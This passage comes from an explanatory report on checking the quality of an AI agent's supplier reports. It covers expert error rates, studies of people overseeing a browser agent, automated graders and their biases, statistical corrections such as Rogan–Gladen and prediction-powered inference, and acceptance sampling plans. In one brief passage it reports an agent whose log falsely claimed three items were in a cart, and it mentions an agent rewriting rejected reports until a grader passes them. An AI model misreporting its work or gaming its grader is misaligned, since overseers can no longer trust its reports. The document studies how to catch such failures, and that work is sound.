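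The same caution applies to the benchmark's later scores. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, puts the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models now match or beat professionals' work much more often, but GPT-5.5's losing about 15% of comparisons doesn't imply that 15% of its work is unfit.

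A later version of the benchmark drops the human reference. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, AI models do the same 220 tasks with access to the web and a command line. Blind comparisons between their outputs produce Elo ratings, as used in chess, with one model fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led the November 2026 table with 1866, and the next two models were within 10 points, well inside the margin of error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that a panel of judges makes the comparisons, and that on the company's similar AA-Briefcase benchmark the panel is three AI models. Elo ratings can help a buyer choose between agents, but they contain no information about p, because a model's rating depends only on how it does against other models.

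### People checking an agent's account of its own work

GDPval's experts compared finished work, but the supplier expert will often read a single report alongside the agent's account of writing it, and that account can mislead her.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running record of its steps and screenshots.

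In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participant and agent together got a wrong result in 16 of 31 runs, excluding those that failed for technical reasons or ran out of time. The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 runs. In six of those runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

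All three kinds of disagreement turned up in that study. One participant believed the agent's claim in its log that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the highest. One person knew that one of the six tuna recipes was missing and considered five "probably good enough".

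In the second study, participants looked at completed tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. The study tested three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are only a rough comparison, but the participants' explanations are consistent with the figures. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan made them less likely to ask whether the agent had carried out each step properly.

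The third study had 12 new participants and compared the original display with an improved one that combined the checklist with links into the full record. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Working back from the published averages shows that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%) under each display. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

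The supplier expert's miss rate should be lower than 46%, because she knows the subject and has an hour, while these participants had about five minutes per task. The 46% figure is also imprecise because it comes from so few answers. But if her m were that high and her f were zero, an agent with 7% unfit reports would appear to have less than 4%.

Software developers take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they had trouble reviewing code written by agents. Some took it as guaranteed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A list of registers searched could reassure the supplier expert in the same way, so she should look at it only after searching the insolvency register herself.

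### Remedies and what each can fix

Calibration sessions address differences in how experts interpret the criteria. Three experts might mark the same ten reports separately, compare their verdicts, and write the answer to each dispute into the specification. That takes 30 hours of reading plus the meeting. Calibration does little about carelessness, and experts who agree after the meeting may still share a mistake. The sessions also need repeating, because experts' idea of a correct result may change when they see a new kind of supplier report. In the Microsoft studies, people's idea of a correct result changed as they saw what the agent produced.

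Double marking, where two experts read the same report without seeing each other's verdict, works better against carelessness. The result depends on what the company does when the two disagree. It can reject the report, accept it, or let a third reader decide. The table assumes that every expert has an f of 5% and an m of 20%, that experts err independently, and that p is 4%.

| Rule | False-rejection rate | Miss rate | Reported share | Hours for 80 reports |
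|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 5% | 20% | 8.0% | 80 |
| Two experts, reject if either does | 9.8% | 4% | 13.2% | 160 |
| Two experts, reject only if both do | 0.3% | 36% | 2.8% | 160 |
| Two experts, third reader for disputes | 0.7% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 168 |

Once the company pays for two readers, a third adds little cost, because only about eight of the 80 reports need one. The reported share is then 4.3%, close to the true 4%. But the experts' mistakes are probably not independent. If a report describes a thorough search that never took place, all three may believe it, and the second and third opinions would then barely lower the miss rate.

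Two readers who disagree can discuss the work, as in the Galen study, instead of bringing in a third reader. Discussion quickly clears up simple oversights, but the more senior or more stubborn reader may win the remaining disagreements.

Having a second expert read every report would take another 80 hours a month, which the company could instead use to inspect 80 more reports. As a compromise, a second expert could mark 20 of each month's 80 reports, with a third reading the two or so that are likely to be disputed, for a total of about 102 hours. One month would show little about how reliable the experts are, but six months would provide 120 double-marked reports.

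Hidden pre-marked items measure f and m more directly. Examination boards use them to monitor their markers. Senior examiners mark some scripts in advance, and the boards mix these, unlabelled, into the ordinary work. The company could do the same with old reports whose faults it knows, or take a good report and delete an insolvency filing from it.

Without such planted reports, estimating the miss rate would take a very long time. Jarmak describes a stream of 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak's alternative is to take 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective outputs, then reweight the results to match the real mix. Even a few dozen defective items leave a wide margin of error. If the supplier expert misses 4 of 20 planted unfit reports,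 her true miss rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

Planting all 20 in one month would also change the test, because about 23 of the 100 reports on her desk would be unfit instead of three in 80, and she might well become more alert. Three or four a month would be less conspicuous, as long as the company leaves them out of the batch's count. Planted reports work best for factual errors. They can't test her taste, because there is no agreed mark to compare her verdict with.

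Blinding hides information that might sway the expert, but it is hard to do completely. OpenAI's researchers removed model names from the file names in GDPval, but they acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Knowing who wrote a piece of work may affect how reviewers judge it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. When still unsure about a change, 19% said they would block it if a human wrote it, and 44% if an AI did. These are self-reports, and experimental results are less consistent. The paper cites one experiment in which reviewers accepted changes slightly less often when these were labelled as machine-written. In another, with 385 developers, the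 label had no clear effect, but people accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex.

If an agent writes all the supplier reports, the company can't usefully hide from the expert that an agent wrote them. But it can hide the other expert's verdict and whether the report comes from a new version of the agent that everyone hopes is better. Hiding these takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing even though the evidence is mixed.

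### What "true quality" means when experts still differ

The formula at the start of this section assumes that each report really is fit or unfit. This is clearly true for some requirements. An insolvency filing can be checked against the public register, and ten experts who overlook it are all wrong. The assumption is less clearly true of a risk rating, because no register contains the correct one.

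Later events will not settle whether an individual report was fit, because some suppliers rightly rated low-risk will fail anyway. The company may also wait years to learn whether a supplier fails. Over several hundred suppliers, it could check whether those rated riskier fail more often. That would test the ratings as a whole, but it would not show which individual reports were unfit.

Another option is to ask whoever knows the question best. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors rejected the agents' research. However, an author has already chosen one way of answering the question and may be hard on others, so a second specialist might have judged the same work differently. Qualified people can also reject work that was accepted before. The research organisation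 METR found that software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that projects had previously merged.

The company can define a supplier report as fit if most qualified experts, each applying the written criteria independently, would pass it. It can't assemble such a panel for every report, but it can do so for a few dozen and compare its usual expert's judgments with the majority's. Her f and m then measure how often she disagrees with the majority. The majority can still be wrong, but this definition gives p a meaning that the company can check.

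The definition is little help with reports that split the panel evenly. Suppose 10% of the reports, 120 a month, are like this. An expert who passes half of them would reject 60, which is 5% of the batch and over the 4% limit even if every other report is fit. A stricter colleague might reject 100 and a more lenient one 20. Whether the agent meets the limit would depend on which expert read the reports that month.

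The company could count contested reports separately from the clearly unfit ones. Or it could let the head of purchasing decide, since her department has to work with the suppliers, and write her decisions into the specification. If she won't sign a contract with any supplier that gets most of its revenue from one customer, the company can require the agent to rate such suppliers as high-risk, even if half the experts think that too cautious. An outside vendor would need to know about such a rule before starting work.

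## Automated graders and how to correct for their errors

Each month, an expert reads 80 of the 1,200 supplier reports. An automated grader could read all of them for a small fraction of the cost. But it makes the same two kinds of mistake as the expert, sometimes much more often, so the company has to know the grader's error rates before relying on its count.

### What test suites and AI graders check

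A test suite checks an output against conditions that someone wrote in advance. For code, it runs the changed program and checks for the expected results. For supplier reports, a script could look up each supplier in the insolvency register and check that the report mentions every filing. Such tests take little effort to run and give consistent results, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. This script would pass a report that mentions a bankruptcy in its last line and still rates the supplier as safe.

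An AI model can read the whole report and judge whether the rating follows from the evidence. Its mistakes are harder to predict, although some are well known. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, mentions that AI graders can favour their own outputs, longer answers, and answers in a particular position.

When the grader compares two reports, it may be biased toward whichever comes first. To correct for this, the company can run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count it as a tie if the grader picks a different report the second time. This bias doesn't arise when the grader checks one report against a specification, but length can affect the verdict in both cases. To test for an effect of length, the company could add a page of harmless background to some rejected reports and see whether they now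 pass.

If the same model writes and grades the reports, it may favour its own style when grading. It may also miss errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't recognise a certain court notice as an insolvency filing will leave it out when writing the report and won't notice the omission when grading it. Using a grader from another developer may help, but models from different developers can have the same gaps.

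AI graders also tend to avoid extreme categories, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). That could do a lot of harm under the supplier specification. If the grader classes a missed bankruptcy as a major error instead of a critical one, the report would pass, because it gets 5 penalty points and becomes unfit only at 10.

### Code that passed its tests but not its maintainers

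Software provides unusually direct evidence of how far a test suite's results can differ from an expert's judgment. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. It uses test suites to check whether an AI model's code change resolves each issue. In a March 2026 study, METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review such changes as they normally would.

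Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written changes covering 95 of the issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, because the code was an old version, but they knew that the changes had passed a test-based grader. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

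Maintainers may reject good code too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

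Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test suite's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejections were about untidy code or project conventions, but others were for faults the tests had missed, such as changes that broke something else or did not fix the issue.

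These figures allow a rough estimate of the test suite's miss rate, m. Five models attempting 95 issues make 475 attempts, and about 265 (56%) passed the tests. If the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points lower, about 32% of the attempts were fit and 68% unfit. Unfit attempts that passed the tests made up 24 of those 68 points, so m was around 35%. The false-rejection rate seems to have been low. Maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid changes for only one issue, though METR did not choose those 31 changes at random.

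The difference can be large on other measures too. METR estimates how long a human would take to do tasks that a given model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success.

METR does not take the gap as proof that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR acknowledges that later models might do better. The 24-point gap is therefore poor evidence about today's agents, but the study still shows that a grader that rarely rejects good work can miss much bad work.

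### Correcting the grader's count

The formula for an expert's mistakes also applies to a grader's. With r as the share of reports that the grader rejects:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The company knows r and wants p. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives r = f + p(1 − m − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves:

p = (r − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI graders.

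Suppose the grader rejects 5% of the supplier reports, f is 1%, and m is 60%. The true share of unfit reports is then (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.60 − 0.01) = 0.04 ÷ 0.39, or about 10%. The company might have thought the batch was just over its 4% limit, but the true share is about two and a half times that limit. Of the 1,200 reports, about 123 are unfit. The grader catches 49 of them, misses 74, and wrongly rejects 11 fit reports, which gives the 60 rejections the company sees.

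A grader can overstate the problem as well as understate it. Its mistakes cancel out, as an expert's can, when p = f ÷ (f + m), which is 1.6% for this grader. It rejects too many reports when p is below that share and too few when p is above it. The company can't tell which way to adjust from an overall agreement rate alone, such as the 66% for GDPval's automated grader.

The company could also apply the formula in reverse to set a limit for the grader. If p were exactly 4%, this grader would reject 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 2.6% of the reports, or 31 a month. If it rejects 45, the batch is probably over the 4% limit, even though 45 is less than 4% of 1,200.

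METR's adjustment is a special case of the same correction. Dividing by 68% gives the same result as the formula if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of fit changes and never accept an unfit one. For a model with 34% of its changes accepted, r is 66%, and (0.66 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0 − 0.32) gives 50%. The adjustment therefore assumes that all the old human-written changes were fit, and that maintainers wrongly reject good agent code as often as good human code.

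### Why the correction can become unstable

The denominator, 1 − m − f, is the share of unfit reports that the grader rejects minus the share of fit reports that it rejects. If a grader rejected 5% of all reports at random, f would be 5% and m would be 95%, so the denominator would be zero. The grader would reject the same number of reports however many were unfit, so no formula could recover p from that number.

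A grader only slightly better than that is nearly as useless. Suppose f is 5% and m is 85%, so the denominator is 0.10. If the grader rejects 66 of the 1,200 reports, the corrected share is 5%. If it rejects 72, the corrected share is 10%. Six more rejections double the estimate, although chance alone typically moves the count by about eight. If the grader rejects 54, the corrected share is −5%, which is impossible.

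The company also has to estimate f and m, and errors in those estimates pass through the same division. If it measures f on a reports known to be fit and m on b reports known to be unfit, and the grader then reads N reports, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/a + p² × m(1 − m)/b] ÷ (1 − m − f)²

In the example with 5% rejected, suppose the company measured f on 200 fit reports and m on 50 unfit ones. The standard error is then 2.9 points, and a 95% interval for the true share runs from roughly 4.5% to 16%. About 70% of the variance comes from the 250 known reports, so the interval would stay wide even with unlimited automated grades. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to the counts that make the interval more reliable in small samples. They also suggest a pilot of about ten reports of each kind to decide how to divide the rest between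 fit and unfit.

The corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one, according to earlier work in epidemiology cited by Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler recommends reporting the correction's denominator, with its own confidence interval, alongside any corrected result.

### Measuring the error rates again

Unlike some alternatives, the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't require the reports used to measure f and m to contain the same share of unfit work as the batch. Lee and colleagues simulated batches in which half the outputs were correct, using calibration sets (outputs whose true status is known) in which 25% to 75% were correct. The correction stayed unbiased throughout, while the other estimators they tried did not. The company can therefore plant old reports with known faults among the ones it grades, as it might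 to test its expert, without matching the batch's share of unfit work.

But the grader must treat fit reports in the planted set the same way as fit reports in the batch, and likewise for unfit ones. Changes in the agent can easily break this condition. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong figures but only 10% of missed insolvency filings. If unfit reports are split evenly between the two faults, m is 50%. The agent's developers then fix all the wrong figures, which lowers p from 8% to 4%. Only the missed filings remain, so m is now 90%. With f at 1%, the grader rejects about 1.4% of the reports, and correcting that with the old m gives a p of 0.7%. The grader has not changed, but the company would think its agent nearly perfect when it is only just within the limit. Much the same happens if the agent rewrites rejected reports until the grader passes them, since the remaining faults are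 the ones the grader misses.

Fiedler shows how badly a reused correction can fail with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and two larger models graded the answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large as grader, the correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

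Mistral's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. This correction increased the error, and its interval made the result look more certain than it was. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

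The shared correction looked safer in mathematics, because the two models were almost equally accurate and Mistral's denominators, 0.40 and 0.52, were close enough for chance to explain the difference. It still put Gemma behind by 9 points. A company choosing between two versions of its agent has the same problem, because a small difference in how well the grader detects each version's faults can outweigh a small difference in quality.

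A change of task can matter as much as a change of agent. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, although the same five models wrote the changes for both projects. GPT-5's changes also had more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. The company should therefore measure f and m again when a new version of the agent arrives, when the agent starts covering a new kind of supplier, and when anyone changes the grader's instructions. A few hidden reports each month would show drift between these occasions, though only slowly.

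### Prediction-powered inference

The expert is already reading a random sample of 80 reports each month, and the company can combine her verdicts with the grader's without estimating f and m at all. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the grader's count and uses the reports that both have read to work out how far off that count is:

estimated p = grader's share in the unread reports + (expert's share − grader's share) in the sample

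Suppose the grader rejects 56 of the 1,120 reports that the expert doesn't read, or 5%. In the sample of 80, she rejects seven (8.75%) and the grader rejects three (3.75%). The grader's share is 5 points too low in the sample, so the estimate for the batch is 5% + 5% = 10%. Her count alone would give 8.75%. The estimate is higher because the grader rejected a smaller share of the sample than of the other reports, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the batch.

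How much this helps depends on the grader. Chen and colleagues give variance formulas for the different methods. The table applies them to a batch with p = 10%, f = 1% and m = 60%, treating the expert's verdicts as correct.

| How the company uses 80 expert verdicts | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Expert's count alone | 3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with f and m measured on the same 80 reports | 5.5 points |
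| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes last because it uses the expert's 80 verdicts only to assess the grader, and not as direct evidence about the batch. The sample also contains only about eight unfit reports, which is very few for measuring m. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In this example, prediction-powered inference is about as precise as having the expert read 103 reports instead of 80, so using the grader saves about 23 hours of her time.

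The plain version can do harm if the grader is poor. When p is 4%, a grader with an f of 10% and an m of 60% would raise the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.9. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

estimated p = expert's share + λ × (grader's share in the unread reports − grader's share in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the plain method, while with a λ of 0 the company uses only the expert's count. The best λ is about 0.7 for the grader in the table and 0 for a grader that rejects reports at random. Fiedler found this version the most dependable of those he tried, although it wasn't reliable in every case. In the biology comparison with Mistral as grader, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

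The company has to choose the weight from the same small sample, which adds some error. At a p of 4%, 80 reports contain only about three unfit ones, so the company will learn very little about how the grader handles unfit work. For this situation, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose estimating p, f and m together while confining f and m to ranges that the expert's verdicts make plausible. If the grader caught one of three unfit reports, for example, m would have to lie between about 35% and 84%. The ranges may be wrong and introduce some bias, but they make the estimate steadier. In the researchers' tests, average squared error fell by up to 9% compared with other methods, and by up to 30% when they also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence.

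Prediction-powered inference seems the better choice for a routine monthly batch, because the expert's random sample provides the data it needs. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the company has a large stock of reports with known faults, or has to judge a batch before the expert can read any of it.

### Whether a grader saves expert time

Calibrating a grader also takes expert time, which the company could instead spend checking the batch directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two uses. Eight AI models answered questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which is text only, and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Each model then graded the other seven models' answers, which made 56 pairings per benchmark. Because the benchmarks come with answer keys, the researchers could calculate every grader's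 true error rates.

They then compared how many human labels (verdicts on single answers) each approach would need to estimate a model's accuracy with the same precision. Calibrating the grader needed fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro. The comparison favoured the graders by assuming that the human labels contained no mistakes, that automated grades were free and unlimited, and that finding the right mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration took no effort.

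A grader that is usually right can still increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number of labels needed by about 30%.

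Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before calibrating a grader saves money overall. For the six favourable pairings, this break-even cost ranged from about 9 cents to $21.55. An expert hour costs more than that, so the price of running the grader probably wouldn't rule out its use on supplier reports, even though grading a report costs more than grading a multiple-choice answer. The obstacle is the grader's error rates, and a low p makes it worse. By the researchers' formula, even a grader that caught every unfit report would need an f below p to save any labels. With a p of 4% and an f of 1%, m would have to be below about 40%.

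Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. None of the seven AI graders they tested beat human-only evaluation, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task, a much smaller model was good enough. Whether an AI grader is good enough therefore depends on the task and can change as graders improve.

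These comparisons leave out prediction-powered inference, which counts the expert's verdicts directly as well as using them to correct the grader. They are therefore evidence against replacing her count with a corrected grade, but not against using the grader's results alongside her count. Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to supplier reports. The graders in Choi and colleagues' study saw only the question, the options and the chosen answer, so in effect they had to solve the question themselves. A grader with access to the insolvency register could check a report against it without knowing anything about the supplier. But risk ratings may be harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, because experts may disagree about the right rating.

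The same study tested a cheaper aid, the model's own stated confidence. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, one of them by 60 points, but answers given with more confidence were generally correct more often. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This gives a valid estimate even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they are used only to form the groups.

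The error depended heavily on how the labels were divided among groups. With 200 labels on GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 points. Taking equal numbers from every group gave 4.56 points, because it put too many labels in small groups. An ideal allocation, which would require knowing the answers in advance, gave 2.41. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, slightly worse than proportional sampling but much better than the equal split. The supplier company could have its agent attach a confidence figure to each report, then sample each confidence group in proportion to its size. It should not send the expert mostly low-confidence reports and then treat her count as typical of the batch.

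### Better results for open-ended answers

RAND's results are more favourable to automated graders. Dev and colleagues tested five AI models as graders on work that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to biology questions, responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured the average difference between the grader's and the experts' scores, as a share of the scale.

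Putting the experts' scoring guide, the task and the answer into a single prompt usually worked better than more elaborate methods. With GPT-4.1 as grader, this simple method had an average error of 13% of the scale on essays, 12% on biology, 10% on harmful requests and 4% on the DNA task. Breaking the scoring guide for harmful requests into a weighted tree of smaller criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 24%. Checking required items one at a time seemed to help the smaller models on the biology questions, but the differences were within the margin of error.

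Non-experts using the same guides had average errors of 16% on essays and 19% on biology. In the researchers' most cautious comparison, the grader's advantage was 3 points on essays and 1.5 on biology, and the biology difference could easily be due to chance. The grader cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. Each subject had only three non-experts, so the researchers describe this comparison as a preliminary pilot. They also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so newer graders might do better.

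These results are compatible with Choi and colleagues' because the two studies measure different things. A small average error doesn't imply a low miss rate. A grader that passed every supplier report would be wrong only about the few unfit ones, but would miss all of them. RAND also compared the graders with non-experts. Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or supplement non-experts, and advise developers to validate the graders against experts. Their recommendation is a good reason to consider a grader if a company was going to give the reports to temporary staff with a checklist, but a much weaker reason to replace the supplier expert.

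The grader may be more useful for finding unfit reports than for counting them. In the example with an f of 1% and a true share of 10%, 49 of the 60 reports the grader rejected were unfit. If the expert spent 60 hours on those 60 reports, she could have 49 unfit ones corrected, whereas 60 reports chosen at random would contain about six. The company would have to keep the results of this reading separate from those of her random sample.

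## How many outputs to inspect and when to reject a batch

To judge a whole month's reports from a sample, the company has to decide how many reports the expert reads and how many of those can be unfit before it rejects the batch. We assume for now that the expert never makes a mistake.

### A plan for 1,200 supplier reports

Published tables give both the sample size and the acceptance number. The sample of 80 is the normal size for a batch this large. The ISO 2859-1 table from QCADVISOR (2023), an inspection firm, gives an acceptance number of 7 for this sample at an AQL of 4.0%. The company therefore accepts the month's reports if the expert finds seven or fewer unfit ones, and otherwise rejects them.

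Seven out of 80 is 8.75%, more than twice the 4% limit. The allowance is there because a sample can, by chance, contain a larger share of unfit reports than the batch does. A cutoff at 4% of the sample (three reports) would reject a batch that is exactly 4% unfit about 40% of the time.

The chance of accepting a batch comes from the binomial formula. With n reports in the sample, an acceptance number of c, and a true share p of unfit reports:

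P(accept) = sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i reports out of n. Each term is the probability of finding exactly i unfit reports. If p is 4%, the chance of finding none in 80 is 0.96^80, or 3.8%, and the chance of finding exactly three is 22.7%. Adding the terms from zero to seven gives 98.5%. Repeating the sum for other values of p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve:

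| True share unfit | Unfit reports in the batch | Chance that the company accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 48 | 98.5% |
| 6% | 72 | 89% |
| 8% | 96 | 69% |
| 10% | 120 | 45% |
| 15% | 180 | 7% |

A company that uses the tables should do this calculation itself. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of the standard, no longer includes a curve for each plan and instead explains how to draw one.

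### The producer's risk and the consumer's risk

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch that is at the AQL, which is 1.5% here. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch the buyer would consider bad. To calculate it, the buyer must choose a second figure, the rejectable quality level. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. Under the plan above, the consumer's risk falls to 10% only when about 14% of the reports are unfit.

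So the plan protects whoever runs the agent much better than it protects the purchasing managers. If 120 reports are unfit, the company will accept the batch almost half the time. A manager told that the reports "passed inspection at 4%" would probably not expect such a batch to be accepted so often.

The tables are designed for a long series of batches, in which inspectors switch to a stricter plan after repeated rejections. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last revision of MIL-STD-105, warns that the AQL alone does not determine the chance of accepting an individual batch. For an isolated batch, such as a one-off review of 1,200 existing suppliers, it recommends choosing a plan by the worst quality the buyer will risk accepting.

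The company can move the risks around by changing the acceptance number, or reduce both by reading more reports:

| Plan | Accepts at 4% unfit | Accepts at 10% unfit | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 32, accept up to 3 | 96% | 60% | 32 |
| Read 80, accept up to 7 | 98.5% | 45% | 80 |
| Read 80, accept up to 4 | 78% | 9% | 80 |
| Read 150, accept up to 10 | 96% | 11% | 150 |

The federal pamphlet on Wifcon allows the sample of 32 when inspections are lengthy or inspectors are scarce. Both conditions apply to the supplier reports, but under that plan, a batch that is 10% unfit is more likely to pass than to fail. If the company can spare 150 hours, the last plan is much better for the purchasing managers.

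The sample needed to tell two levels of quality apart grows quickly as the levels get closer. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with batches of 500 items, where the buyer wants to accept 95% of batches in which 5% of items are unfit, but only 20% of bad batches. This takes a sample of 51 if "bad" means 15% unfit, but 226, nearly half the batch, if it means 8%.

### Why the size of the sample matters more than its share of the batch

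A sample of 80 reports is 6.7% of a batch of 1,200, but it would be almost as informative about a batch of 12,000, so the larger batch doesn't need a sample of 800. The binomial formula doesn't include the size of the batch because it assumes the batch is unlimited. The exact formula for a finite batch is the hypergeometric one, which accounts for the fact that each report the expert reads leaves one fewer to draw. For a batch of 1,200 that is 10% unfit, using the exact formula lowers the calculated chance of acceptance from 45% to 44%.

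Inspecting a fixed percentage of each batch works badly for small batches. At 6.7%, the expert would read only eight reports from a batch of 120. Even if the company accepted the batch only when all eight were fit, it would accept a batch that was 10% unfit about 42% of the time, much as before. It would also reject more than a quarter of batches that were only 4% unfit. For a batch of 12,000, the expert would read 800 reports. With the same cutoff of 8.75%, the company would almost never reject a batch that was 4% unfit, and would accept one that was 10% unfit about one time in eight. This plan is much more reliable, but it would take the expert 800 hours.

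tianpan.co claims that fixed percentages over-inspect small batches and under-inspect large ones. This is the wrong way round by the blog's own figures, which are a sample of 50 for a batch of 500 and 125 for a batch of 3,200. That is 10% of the small batch and 4% of the large one.

The tables do use larger samples for larger batches, partly because a wrong decision about a large batch has worse consequences. But the sample size rises in steps that can be hard to justify. If the agent wrote 1,201 reports instead of 1,200, the sample would rise from 80 to 125 and the acceptance number would rise to 10. The chance of accepting a batch that was 10% unfit would then fall from 45% to 28%. A company that chooses its sample from the curve can ignore these steps.

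### Allowing for the inspector's mistakes

All these figures assume that the expert makes no mistakes. If she does, the number of reports she rejects depends on the reported share, p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which replaces p in the binomial formula. The table applies this to the plan with 80 reports and an acceptance number of 7.

| Inspector | Accepts at 4% unfit | Accepts at 10% unfit |
|---|---|---|
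| No mistakes | 98.5% | 45% |
| Misses 30%, wrongly rejects 2% | 96% | 59% |
| Misses 20%, wrongly rejects 5% | 69% | 20% |
| Misses 30%, wrongly rejects 32% | almost never | almost never |

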